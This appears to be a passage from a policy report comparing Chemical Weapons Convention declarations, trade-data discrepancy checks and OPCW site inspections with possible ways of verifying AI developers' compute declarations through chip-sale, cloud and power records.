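| 29 April 1997 | The Convention takes effect |
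| 21 October 1998 | The Act that lets the government require declarations from firms becomes law |
| June 1999 | An executive order tells agencies to write the rules |
| July 1999 | The Commerce Department publishes draft rules |
| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department issues the final rules |
| 30 March 2000 | Firms' deadline |
| 8 May 2000 | The Commerce Department announces that the government has submitted industry information to the OPCW |

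Firms accounted for only three of the 36 months. Before October 1998 the government had no specific power to demand the information. The Commerce Department (1999) cites an Act passed that month as its authority to require declarations, reports and access for inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* blames years of delay and wrangling between agencies.

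Once the rules existed, firms seem to have responded quickly. The Commerce Department's first submission covered 84 sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals, and officials were still processing information on about 475 others, according to BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). That made roughly 559 sites in total, less than six weeks after the firms' deadline. Six years later the department counted about 600, so the first round probably reached most of the sites that should have declared. The comparison is rough because plants opened and closed in between.

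Because of the delay, the OPCW could not inspect American plants in 1999 as planned, and it moved some of those inspections to other countries. Other members resented having their industries inspected more often than American ones. By May 2000, inspectors had made more than 300 visits to industrial sites outside the United States, including some owned by subsidiaries of American companies.

### What the OPCW tried

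In November 2007 the Executive Council adopted a decision on late declarations. It asked states to file on time and the Secretariat to keep telling them what they had to send. States that expected difficulties were to warn the Secretariat early, and those that missed a deadline were to explain why and say whether they wanted help. The decision relies on requests and does not fine late states.

Each January the Secretariat sends every member a reminder of the coming deadline. It teaches officials from National Authorities how to identify declarable activities and collect the data, and in 2024 it raised late declarations at four regional meetings and several training events. It also publishes the names of the states that have filed and the date each part arrived, and it contacts states that declared the previous year but have not filed since.

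Few governments use the early warning. Only Ireland gave notice of difficulties with its declaration for 2023, when 20 states were late, and only Denmark did so for 2024, when 21 were late. Three states (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore) did so for 2025.

The timing makes it hard to credit the 2007 decision with the improvement. The declarations for 2007 were the first due after it, and 47 states were late, the second-highest number on record. For the years 2007 to 2012, an average of 40 states were late, compared with 36 for the previous five years. The number then fell from 39 for 2012 to 22 for 2013, more than six years after the decision.

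Online filing came too late to explain that drop. States could already send their data as electronic files, but the OPCW didn't open its online Secure Information Exchange until July 2014, after the March deadline for the 2013 declarations. The system could have contributed to the later fall from 22 late states to eight, and the OPCW reported in 2015 that it was starting to make declarations more punctual. But only 29 states had registered by the end of that year, and even for 2023, only 41 of the 102 states that sent any declaration used it.

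Direct help is a more plausible cause. The OPCW attributes significant improvements to its sustained work with the states concerned. Its summary of verification in 2015, published in September 2016, covers 15 states that had been more than 30 days late with their declarations for 2013 and at least twice before. Nine of them filed on time for 2014. That is encouraging, but some would probably have improved anyway, because the OPCW picked them out after a bad year.

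Every member received the same decision and the same reminders, so there is no comparison group for judging their effect. States may also have become more punctual because their officials gained experience. The reminders and training continued after 2018, yet the average number of late states rose from 15.5 to 20.4, partly because of the pandemic. Small changes from year to year mean little because the OPCW's own figures differ by a few states. For 2014, its 2016 summary implies 14 late states, while its 2025 chart shows 17.

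### National laws and penalties

Governments depend on firms for the information they declare, and in many countries officials have little legal power to obtain it. In 2004, according to GAO, fewer than 40% of members had passed laws making it a crime to break the Convention's rules. The situation has since improved. By July 2025, 130 of the 193 members had reported laws that covered all the basic requirements, which include penalties and a legal basis for writing regulations. Another 36 had reported laws that covered some of them. The remaining 27 had either passed no such law or not told the OPCW about one.

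These figures come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) and rely on governments' own reports. Only nine of the 27 answered that year's questionnaire. The comparison with 2004 is also inexact, because members agreed on new criteria in 2013. Some states with declarable plants have not yet reported the additional rules the Convention requires for industry.

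Penalties for failing to declare are modest where they exist. Under the American Act of 1998, a firm that fails to submit a required report faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. A knowing violation is a crime. In Britain, it is an offence to miss the deadline set in a notice without reasonable excuse.

In India, firms must file by 31 January, two months before the government's own deadline. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), has a section on the consequences of declaring, which says that a firm will receive a site code and may be inspected. The guidelines don't mention what happens to a firm that doesn't declare.

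India sent its declaration for 2023 to The Hague on 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after its firms' deadline. It sent its declaration for 2024 on 28 March 2025. The United States, whose firms file by the end of February, sent most of its declaration for 2024 on the same day.

None of the three governments appears to publish the share of firms that file late or the number it has penalised, so the evidence on firms is indirect. The start of declarations in the United States and the nearly complete yearly updates on OCPFs both suggest that firms can file promptly once they have clear rules and a deadline. Neither shows how many firms should have filed but never did.

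### Filing under the AI rules

The American compute order never produced a comparable record, because the Commerce Department ran only one survey before President Trump revoked the order. The department sent that survey within three months of the order, whereas collecting declarations from the chemical industry took almost three years. It could move faster because it used an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry.

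The laws now in force, or about to be, require different things of developers and carry much larger penalties.

| Rule | What the company must send | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, American firms | Yearly declarations | $5,000 per reporting violation, before inflation, and prosecution for knowing violations |
| Executive Order 14110 survey (revoked) | Answers to the survey | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal |
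| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and, for large developers, regular summaries of certain risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosures and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

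For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. A fine that large could make a developer far more careful about its paperwork than a chemical firm facing a fine of a few thousand dollars. It could also make a developer near the threshold more likely to dispute whether the rule applies, since admitting that it does brings costly duties beyond filing a form.

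The EU's duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. That month it sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers. Such requests can bring in missing information without a penalty, as can the OPCW's letters to states that have stopped reporting.

Calculating a filing rate for the EU would require a count of the models whose providers should have notified the Commission. The OPCW can start from the previous year's declarations, but the Commission began with no such list. Outsiders could use Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but the resulting rate would be misleading for now. All 33 came out before August 2025, and the Act gives providers of models already on the market by then until August 2027 to comply. Some of Epoch's compute estimates are also too close to the threshold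 to determine whether a notice was due.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the safety incident reports it receives, with the companies' names removed. These summaries can give the number of reports but not the share of incidents that developers reported, because nobody else keeps a full list of incidents. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This is the duty that most resembles a chemical declaration. The office could easily check whether these summaries arrive on time, since it would expect one from each large developer every quarter.

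### Energy reports from European data centres

An EU energy rule already covers many of the buildings where developers might train models. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand must report on matters such as energy use, water use and waste heat. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Member governments set the penalties.

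The European energy rule's threshold of 500 kilowatts is very low compared with those for AI. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to about ten kilowatts, so roughly 400 chips are enough to reach it. The revoked American order would have required reports from clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more, if it counted 16-bit operations. The European rule therefore applies to sites around 250 times smaller, including many that never train an AI model.

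Both rules use the capacity of the equipment rather than the amount of work it does, so an operator knows before the year begins whether it must report. That should make the duty easier to recognise than one based on training compute, where a developer's duty to report can depend on how it counts the compute. A regulator still has to find the operators. To calculate a response rate, it must estimate how many data centres exceed 500 kilowatts, and operators that never report are the hardest to count.

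## Checking declarations against other records

The OPCW can look for errors in declarations of trade in scheduled chemicals without visiting a plant, because the exporting and importing states must both declare the same trade. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, and the two sides' figures didn't match for 567 of them (70%), according to the OPCW's annual report. The mismatches involved 89 states.

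A chip maker's sales records and a buyer's declaration of its computing cluster also cover the same chips, so a government could compare them in the same way.

### How the comparison works

The comparison uses the national totals, which give trade by chemical, country and year. A "transfer" in these counts therefore seems to be a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, and may cover many shipments.

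OPCW (2019) defines a transfer discrepancy as a difference between the two states' figures greater than the chemical's declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and one tonne for most of Schedule 2. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two forms. Either one state declares a trade above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or both declare it but their figures are too far apart.

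Because the tolerance is a fixed weight, it is strict for large trades and loose for small ones. A 3,000-tonne trade in a Schedule 3 chemical fails the test if the two countries' figures differ by a little over 1%. A 25-tonne trade passes even if the importer never declares it. States declared 1,613 transfers for 2023, and about half were too small to count towards the 70%.

### The mismatch rate since 2012

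| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Mismatched | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 748 | 509 | 68% | 80 |
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The rate was also 68% for 2012 and 67% for 2013, so it has barely changed in a decade. OPCW (2022) reported the highest figure, for 2020, without explaining it. Late filing is an unlikely cause, because 75% of states filed on time that year, compared with 67% the year before. The pandemic may have delayed shipments past the end of the year, but that is a guess.

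Accuracy may have improved slightly despite the steady rate. Declared trade in Schedule 3 chemicals grew from about 358,000 tonnes in 2014 to 569,000 in 2023, and when trades are larger, a smaller percentage error can exceed 30 tonnes.

Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. The sending and receiving states normally both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer, then declare it again in their annual reports. Both states declared 99 of the 108 transfers for 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023. This count covers only whether both sides reported a transfer, not whether the amounts agreed. The transfers are also few and tiny, totalling 0.3 grams in 2017. Still, two governments can more easily agree about a shipment that both announced in advance than about a yearly total that each compiled from its firms' paperwork.

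### Why the figures differ

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains the main causes of discrepancies to officials answering a query. Drafting errors are among the most frequent. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half tonnes in others.

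Officials also confuse chemicals. In one of the guidance's examples, state A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and less than 30 tonnes of triethanolamine, both Schedule 3 chemicals, to state B. State B declares imports of 20 and 32 tonnes, respectively. The figures for methyldiethanolamine differ by 35 tonnes, so the OPCW sends a query. State A then finds that it recorded 20 tonnes of triethanolamine as methyldiethanolamine. After the correction, state A's figures are 35 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and 31 tonnes of triethanolamine. The remaining 15-tonne gap for methyldiethanolamine is unexplained but below the limit, so the OPCW stops pursuing it.

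Mixtures cause mismatches even when both governments follow the rules, because a state may set a stricter concentration cut-off than the agreed one. If the exporter's cut-off is 10% and the importer uses the agreed 30%, the exporter counts mixtures between 10% and 30% that the importer leaves out. In the guidance's example, the exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer declares 21. Neither has to correct its declaration, so the mismatch can return every year.

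Trading companies create a similar problem. Some governments collect figures only from firms that individually trade more than the threshold, so they miss small traders whose combined trade exceeds it. In one example, the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state declares 2.6. Members agreed in 2002 that states should add up every firm's trade, but the guidance doesn't require them to amend their declarations in such cases.

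A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a mismatch in both years. Officials may also record a transit country as a shipment's destination, or may not know about trade through a free port. Late filing causes mismatches too, and OPCW (2013) notes that the state which filed on time then has to answer a query caused by its partner's delay.

One trade can produce three mismatches even when the two sides agree on the total. In another of the guidance's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number. The importer declares the two ingredients separately, at 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, which also add up to 58. Comparing the declarations by registry number gives three gaps, of 58, 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes.

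The annual reports don't divide the mismatches by cause, so outsiders can't tell which cause matters most.

### A mismatch as evidence of diversion

Diversion means moving a chemical from its declared use to a weapons programme. A mismatch is weak evidence of diversion because it has so many innocent causes. Suppose diversion always produces a mismatch and honest trade produces one 70% of the time. A mismatch then raises the probability of diversion by a factor of at most 1.4 (1 divided by 0.7). If one transfer in 100 involved diversion, about 1.4 in every 100 mismatched transfers would.

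The two figures can also match when chemicals have been diverted. An importer can declare a shipment correctly and misuse it later, and a smuggler can avoid declaring a shipment in either country.

The Secretariat would learn more by comparing a country's imports with the activities the country declares. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it could check whether declared plants consumed roughly what the country imported, allowing for stocks and for users too small to declare. It can't do this for Schedule 3 chemicals, because plants declare only how much they produce.

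The trade comparison is better at finding errors and omissions. If a country declares no imports of a chemical that its neighbours declare exporting to it, its National Authority probably doesn't know about some of its traders.

### Queries, workshops and customs codes

The Secretariat sends both states letters listing their mismatches. In 2017 it added a database module to record states' explanations, so later letters can leave out resolved cases. Each case now has its own key, which lets officials discuss it by email without naming the other country or revealing confidential trade data.

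States respond to a discrepancy on a standard form by choosing a cause from a list. If they choose an error, such as a wrong quantity, the Secretariat treats the form as a correction to the declaration. They can also choose "not identified", which means they have checked their records and found no mistake. If both states do this, the OPCW has two confirmed figures that contradict each other. The OPCW published a revised guide to the form in 2024, including a French version, *Guide pour remplir le formulaire de réponse relatif aux disparités* (2024).

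The OPCW also brings trading partners together to resolve mismatches. According to its *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025), 28 people from 16 states attended a workshop on this in Madrid in October 2024. Sixteen states form 120 possible pairs of trading partners, so the workshop could in principle have dealt with many cases, but the OPCW doesn't report how many the workshop resolved.

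New customs codes were meant to help officials identify the chemicals. Customs officers classify goods using the Harmonized System, an international list of codes. A chemical without its own code shares one with other substances, so officials can't pick it out of trade statistics. In 2010 the OPCW began working with the World Customs Organization, which maintains the list, to give the most traded scheduled chemicals their own codes. The first 33 took effect in January 2017. The OPCW planned codes for another 15 in the 2022 edition, but OPCW (2021) later gave the number as 13.

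The mismatch rate was 68% for 2014, 66% for 2017 and 71% for 2019, so the first codes had no obvious lasting effect. The rates for 2022 and 2023 were close to the 2019 rate. This doesn't prove that the codes failed, because they can't correct year-end timing or differences in national rules. They may also have helped customs officers notice trade that only one side had previously recorded, which would add mismatches until the other side caught up.

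### Open sources

The comparison of trade figures uses only what governments declare. Trade publications, company websites, patents and satellite images could show what governments have left out. The 2015 working group on verification criticised the Secretariat for making only "very limited" use of such open sources. In 2011, an advisory panel had found it hard to understand why the Secretariat didn't do more.

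The working group was mainly concerned with whether declarations were complete. Under the Convention, inspectors can check whether a state has described its declared plants correctly, but they have no procedure for checking whether it has declared every plant it should. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, combines declarations with open sources to assess a country's whole nuclear programme.

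The group recommended that the Secretariat use open sources routinely, with specialist staff and strict rules for checking the information. It proposed using these sources to help governments find plants they had missed and to resolve mismatches in trade data. Conclusions would still have to rest on the OPCW's own findings. The group also wanted officials to visit National Authorities and review how they collect data, which might allow fewer plant inspections.

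Most of the changes described in the annual reports concern software for declared data. The Secretariat has been replacing its analysis tools, but paused the project in 2024 with about 60% of one main component complete. It is also rebuilding its database of industry declarations. In its report for 2023, the OPCW expected to finish the database at the end of 2025, but by the end of 2024 the work was 40% complete and the target had moved to the end of 2026. Better software could speed up the comparison of declarations, but it can't reveal a plant that appears in none of them. It is unclear whether the Secretariat now uses open sources routinely.

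### Records that could confirm a compute declaration

A government checking a compute declaration could draw on several kinds of record, but it can't yet demand all of them.

| Record | Declaration it could test | Can a government demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Clusters abroad | Yes, in the United States |
| Chip sales within the United States | Clusters at home | No regular reporting duty |
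| Cloud customers' use of chips | Training runs | US reporting rule proposed in 2024 but not adopted before the order behind it was revoked |
| Developers' own compute records | Training compute | Yes, in the EU, from providers of general-purpose models |
| Data centres' power demand and energy use | Cluster size | Yes, in the EU, from 500 kilowatts |
| Satellite images | Cluster size | No demand needed, since anyone can buy them |
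| Logs kept by the chips themselves | Training compute | No, still a proposal |

American exporters already report the recipient, quantity and value of controlled chips to the government. Sellers don't file similar reports for sales inside the United States, although the Commerce Department could probably request them under the Defense Production Act, the law it used for its 2024 survey of AI developers. Even full sales figures would miss chips that companies design for their own use, as Google does. For those, the government would need production records from the factories.

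A customer can also rent chips in another country without importing any. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To know whether the rule applies, a company has to find out who uses the data centre, and the government can ask for that information when it considers a licence. But the rule covers only one group of customers and does not create a general register of training runs.

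**Cloud records.** Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. If a developer rents 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 140 days, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations at their maximum 16-bit speed. In practice they might achieve 25% to 40% of that, or 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

The bill therefore can't show whether the run exceeded a threshold of 10^26, but it can expose a large understatement. For example, a declared total of 10^25 would mean the chips ran at about 3% of their maximum speed. The developer might have a good explanation, such as using most of the chips to serve customers, but its logs should support that explanation.

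Eight H100s draw at most about ten kilowatts, so 80,000 draw at most about 100 megawatts. If a site declares 80,000 chips and electricity records show its servers drawing 115 megawatts, it must have more equipment than it declared. A draw below 100 megawatts doesn't confirm the declaration, however. At 80 megawatts, the site could have 80,000 chips working moderately hard or 100,000 working less hard.

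The regulator also has to know what the meter covers. If cooling and other equipment add 25% to the chips' power draw, a building with 80,000 busy chips draws 125 megawatts, the same as 100,000 busy chips alone. The EU's reports help because operators give the power demand of the computing equipment separately from total energy use.

Satellite images can show a building's size, electrical equipment and cooling units. Epoch AI uses these images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large AI data centres. The images can show that a site is far too big for its declaration, but not whether every rack inside is full.

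Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. This would test the declared computation directly, which sales and power records can't do. But it requires chips that owners can't easily tamper with and a list of who owns them. Chips without the feature would remain outside the system for years.

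The available records are also split between governments. The United States has export data but no longer requires declarations of clusters to compare it with. The EU receives notices about models and reports about data centres, but the AI Act's information requests go to model providers, not chip sellers. To match sales with declarations, the two governments would have to share data or each collect the records it lacks.

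### A seller reports 100,000 chips and a buyer declares 80,000

Suppose a country requires operators to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s, and a chip maker reports selling 100,000 to a company that declares only 80,000. Running at a third of their maximum 16-bit speed, the 20,000 undeclared chips could train a model with 10^25 operations in about 17 days, or one with 10^26 in about 175 days.

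If the country copied the Convention and ignored gaps smaller than its reporting threshold, it would still catch this gap, but it would miss it if it used the threshold in the revoked American order, about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A regulator would do better to set the tolerance separately from the reporting threshold, at perhaps a few hundred chips.

There are several innocent explanations, most of which resemble a cause of chemical mismatches.

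| Possible explanation | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The last 20,000 chips left the seller in December and arrived in January | Delivery notes, and a matching rise in the buyer's next declaration |
| The chips are in storage until a building or its power supply is ready | Warehouse records and a count of the boxes |
| The buyer placed 5,000 chips at each of four sites, all below the threshold | A list of the buyer's sites, with the number of chips at each |
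| A server maker bought the chips and sold 20,000 to someone else | The server maker's invoices and the other customer's declaration |
| A leasing company owns 20,000 chips, and each company expected the other to declare them | The lease |
| The seller and the buyer count in different units | Product numbers on the invoice |

The last explanation can arise if the order also included newer products that combine two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. An order of 60,000 single-die chips and 20,000 double-die packages contains 80,000 packages and 100,000 dies, so one company could truthfully report 80,000 and the other 100,000.

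The regulator should start by asking both companies for serial numbers and delivery dates. Unlike tonnes of solvent, chips can be numbered individually, so comparing the seller's list with the buyer's would show which 20,000 chips are missing from the buyer's and when they left the seller. If they all left in the last week of December, timing is the likely cause. If they left in March, the buyer has more to explain.

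Next, the buyer should say where each missing chip is, and the regulator can check the answer against warehouse, lease or resale records. If the buyer claims to have resold the chips, the new owner's records should list the same serial numbers. The regulator can also ask for the declared site's electricity data. If the servers there draw more than 100 megawatts, that would suggest at least some of the missing chips are running there.

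Concealment becomes the most likely explanation if the buyer signed for the chips but can't account for them, changes its story when the records contradict it, or names a location where inspectors don't find them. The chips may instead have gone to a smuggler, in which case the buyer's declaration of 80,000 could be an accurate count of what it still has.

The value of this check depends on how often honest companies fail it. Suppose one buyer in 100 is hiding chips and always produces a mismatch. If 70% of honest buyers also produce one, as in chemical trade, only about one mismatch in 70 involves concealment. If serial numbers and common counting rules cut that 70% to 5%, about one mismatch in six does, and a regulator could investigate every case.

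## Inspecting declared sites

Comparing records can expose a mismatch, but explaining it often requires a site visit. OPCW inspectors visited 200 declared industrial sites in 2024. They recommended adding information to the declaration in more than half of these visits. Missing records or blocked access did not prevent them from confirming compliance at any of these sites.

Inspectors could check a computing cluster by much the same procedure as a chemical plant, but the procedure might not show what the cluster had produced. Chemical production leaves stock, waste and invoices, whereas a cluster can look the same after a training run as it did before.

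### How the OPCW chooses sites

The OPCW bases inspections for the most sensitive chemicals more on risk than on random selection. According to the OPCW, the number and length of visits to a Schedule 1 facility depend on its chemicals, characteristics and activities. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors assess the risk during their first visit, and that assessment guides how often they return. The OPCW's *Assessment of the Risk Posed by a Schedule 2 Plant Site*, which members adopted in 1997, warns that a fixed list of factors may not be enough to judge this risk.

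OCPFs are far more numerous, and the treaty tells the Secretariat to pick them at random. The draw is weighted, though. Two OPCW officials, Gulay and Forman, explained the method in *Data Analytics and the CWC* (2015). A computer program first calculates a score for each site from its declaration:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals, and M depends on the declared production range. G depends on the type of product, P on whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and A on whether inspectors have been there before. Because of the exponent, a site with four plants scores eight times as high as an otherwise identical site with one.

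The program then sorts each country's never-inspected sites into thirds by score. The top thirds from every country form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Previously inspected sites go into pool D. For 2015, the program drew 169 sites from the four pools.

| Pool | Sites drawn for 2015 | Sites in the pool (estimate) | Chance of a visit that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, highest scores | about 115 | 970 | 12% |
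| B, middle scores | 13 or 14 | 970 | 1.4% |
| C, lowest scores | about 7 | 970 | 0.7% |
| D, already visited | 34 | 1,360 | 2.5% |

The pool sizes are estimates. There were 4,278 inspectable OCPFs at the time of the draw, and the table assumes that these included all of the about 1,360 OCPFs inspectors had visited before 2015. If some of the visited sites had closed, the other pools were larger and the chances in them slightly lower.

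The method steers inspectors towards the more relevant plants. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the highest-scoring group made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs and received 40% of the visits planned for 2022. Within a pool, however, the score has little effect. Low-scoring sites made up 14% of pool A that year but received 25% of its planned visits. This is probably partly because the program sorts each country's sites separately, so a country whose plants all score poorly still has some in pool A.

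Schedule 3 sites go through a separate weighted draw, which the Executive Council approved in 1999.

### Limits on visits to one country

The Convention caps the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive in a year at three plus 5% of the sites it declares in those two tiers, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites can therefore have at most one in five inspected each year, while a country with 1,000 can have at most one in fifty inspected.

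According to India's National Authority, the country received 383 industry inspections between 1997 and mid-June 2024. The combined annual number for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs reached the cap of 20 in 2014 and 2017, and never exceeded it.

When a country reaches its inspection cap, the Secretariat moves the remaining inspections to other countries. This probably helps explain why Asia, with 58% of the world's inspectable sites in 2015, received only 42% of industry inspections. Western Europe and the countries grouped with it had 32% of the sites and received 41% of the inspections.

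The cap is likely to matter more over time, because the plants that inspectors have never visited are increasingly in the countries where it is most restrictive. By 2022, three-quarters of the states with inspectable sites had few or no unvisited OCPFs left, while four states still had between 50 and 350 unvisited sites in each of the three pools.

Members also want visits spread widely. Under guidelines from 2011, at least half of the states with inspectable sites, and preferably 60%, should receive a visit each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 such states, or 53%. In 2025 inspectors went to 39 states, which was just under half if about 80 still had inspectable sites.

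### A visit, step by step

The amount of notice and the time allowed depend on the type of site.

| Type of site | Minimum notice | Time allowed on site | Records checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country | No limit | Past three years |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours | Past three years |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | Past year |
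| OCPF | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | Past year |

In every case, inspectors also look at records for the current year up to the day of the visit, and they have up to 24 more hours to write their report. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2015) provides for 72 hours' notice before the first inspection of a Schedule 1 facility.

According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, the Authority telephones the firm as soon as it hears from The Hague. Two to four inspectors then fly to one of several designated airports, where British officials check their passports, equipment and inspection mandate, which sets out the purpose of the visit. The inspectors must reach the plant within 12 hours of landing. British officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with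 them throughout.

The firm begins by briefing the inspectors for up to three hours. They need the briefing because the declaration doesn't describe the manufacturing process, so they arrive knowing very little about how the plant works. They may then tour the site before agreeing a plan with their hosts.

Inspectors see the plants that make or use the declared chemicals, and they also ask to see warehouses, waste treatment, laboratories, pilot plants and disused buildings. Their requests typically include the first-aid room, the fire station and the security office. The guide tells firms to expect questions about special detectors, air filters and the medicines on site, presumably because a plant that secretly made a nerve agent would need unusual protection for its workers. Inspectors can watch staff operate the equipment but don't operate it themselves.

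Next, the inspectors compare the declaration with the firm's original records, such as production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. For scheduled chemicals, they calculate a mass balance, which tests whether all of the chemical that came in has been used, removed or kept in stock. Suppose a firm began the year with four tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, bought 46, used 43 and lost one as waste. It should have six tonnes left. If the tanks hold three, the firm has to explain where the missing three tonnes went.

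The check at an OCPF is lighter because inspectors only need to confirm the total quantity the site made in the previous year. They also look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, as they do at every site outside the Schedule 1 tier.

Inspectors sometimes ask for samples, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. The plant's own staff take the samples while the inspectors watch, and two more people usually join the inspection team to analyse them. They can work in a laboratory of about 20 square metres at or near the plant, using a portable instrument that separates a mixture and compares its components with the OPCW's library of chemical data.

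Inspectors rarely take samples. According to the OPCW, they did so at 11 industry visits in 2015, two in total from 2020 to 2023, and six in 2024. Sampling can reveal a listed chemical that shouldn't be there, including traces left after production has stopped, but it can't confirm how many tonnes a plant made last year.

**Report.** Before leaving, the inspectors show the firm and the government a draft of their findings, and both can suggest corrections. The final report usually follows within two weeks. Inspectors record problems at three levels of seriousness:

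- *Gather further information* covers small differences, such as a wrong address, product code or number of plants. The firm normally corrects these in its next declaration.
- *Issue requiring further attention* covers serious errors, such as an undeclared plant on the site or a badly wrong production figure. The government has to follow it up, often by sending a corrected declaration.
- *Uncertainty* means that the inspectors couldn't do the mass balance or couldn't rule out Schedule 1 production, because records were missing or the firm restricted access.

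An uncertainty suggests to every other member that the state may not be complying. A British firm that causes one by keeping poor records or blocking access can be prosecuted, and India makes it an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection.

### What inspectors found

The table shows the number of visits and, in brackets, the share of inspectable sites that received one.

| Type of site | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
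|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 (41%) | 11 (39%) | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 (23%) | 42 (18%) | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 (5%) | 10 (3%) | 10 |
| OCPF | 169 (4%) | 137 (3%) | 130 |
| Total | 241 | 200 | 200 |

The figures for 2025 come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), which doesn't report what the inspectors found. Coverage of Schedule 2 sites fell between 2015 and 2024 because states declared more sites above the inspection threshold while the number of visits stayed the same.

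The OPCW made 241 inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The total rose to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. In India, at least, inspectors gave priority to the more sensitive sites in 2021, when they visited seven Schedule 2 sites and no OCPFs. In 2019, 19 of their 25 visits there were to OCPFs. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General has warned that poor security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries may prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

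Of the 200 visits in 2024, only 11 (5.5%) raised issues requiring further attention, but in 108 (54%) inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three visits were wasted because declaration errors had wrongly listed OCPFs as open to inspection.

In 2015, inspectors raised issues requiring further attention on ten of 241 visits, a slightly lower rate. They also made 179 minor observations, but one visit can produce several, so that total isn't comparable with the 108 visits in 2024. Seven visits in 2015 were to sites that weren't inspectable.

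Of the ten serious cases in 2015, six arose at Schedule 2 sites (14% of those visited), three at Schedule 3 sites (16%) and one at an OCPF (0.6%). Schedule 2 sites have far more to declare, and inspectors check three years of their records, so inspectors have more chances to find an error. The OPCW doesn't seem to have given the same breakdown for 2024.

### Estimating errors at sites that inspectors didn't visit

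The error rate at visited sites overstates the rate across all declared sites, because inspectors visit the tiers with the most errors more often. If each tier's 2015 rate held for all its inspectable sites, there would have been serious errors at about 26 Schedule 2 sites, 62 Schedule 3 sites and 25 OCPFs. The total is about 113 of 4,772 sites, or 2.4%, compared with 4.1% of the sites visited.

The OCPF figure rests on a single case, so the true rate in that tier could easily have been anywhere from almost zero to about 3%. The absence of recorded uncertainties at 137 OCPFs inspected in 2024 is similarly limited evidence. If inspectors had drawn those sites purely at random, the result would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with problems of this kind at up to 2% of OCPFs, or nearly 100 sites. It would be much less likely if one site in ten had such problems.

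These estimates also assume that an inspection finds every problem. An OCPF gets at least five days' notice, and the firm itself produces the records that inspectors check. A careless firm is unlikely to correct its records in that time, but one that planned to deceive inspectors could have prepared consistent false records years earlier.

The inspection program selects sites only from the declared list, so it doesn't cover sites that a state never declared. Inspectors can find an undeclared plant inside a declared site, which would count as an issue requiring further attention. They can also find a site that shouldn't be on the list, as they did three times in 2024. But if a country left out 100 factories, the error rate among its declared sites could still be zero. A challenge inspection can reach an undeclared site, but only if another member requests it.

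### The chance of a visit over ten years

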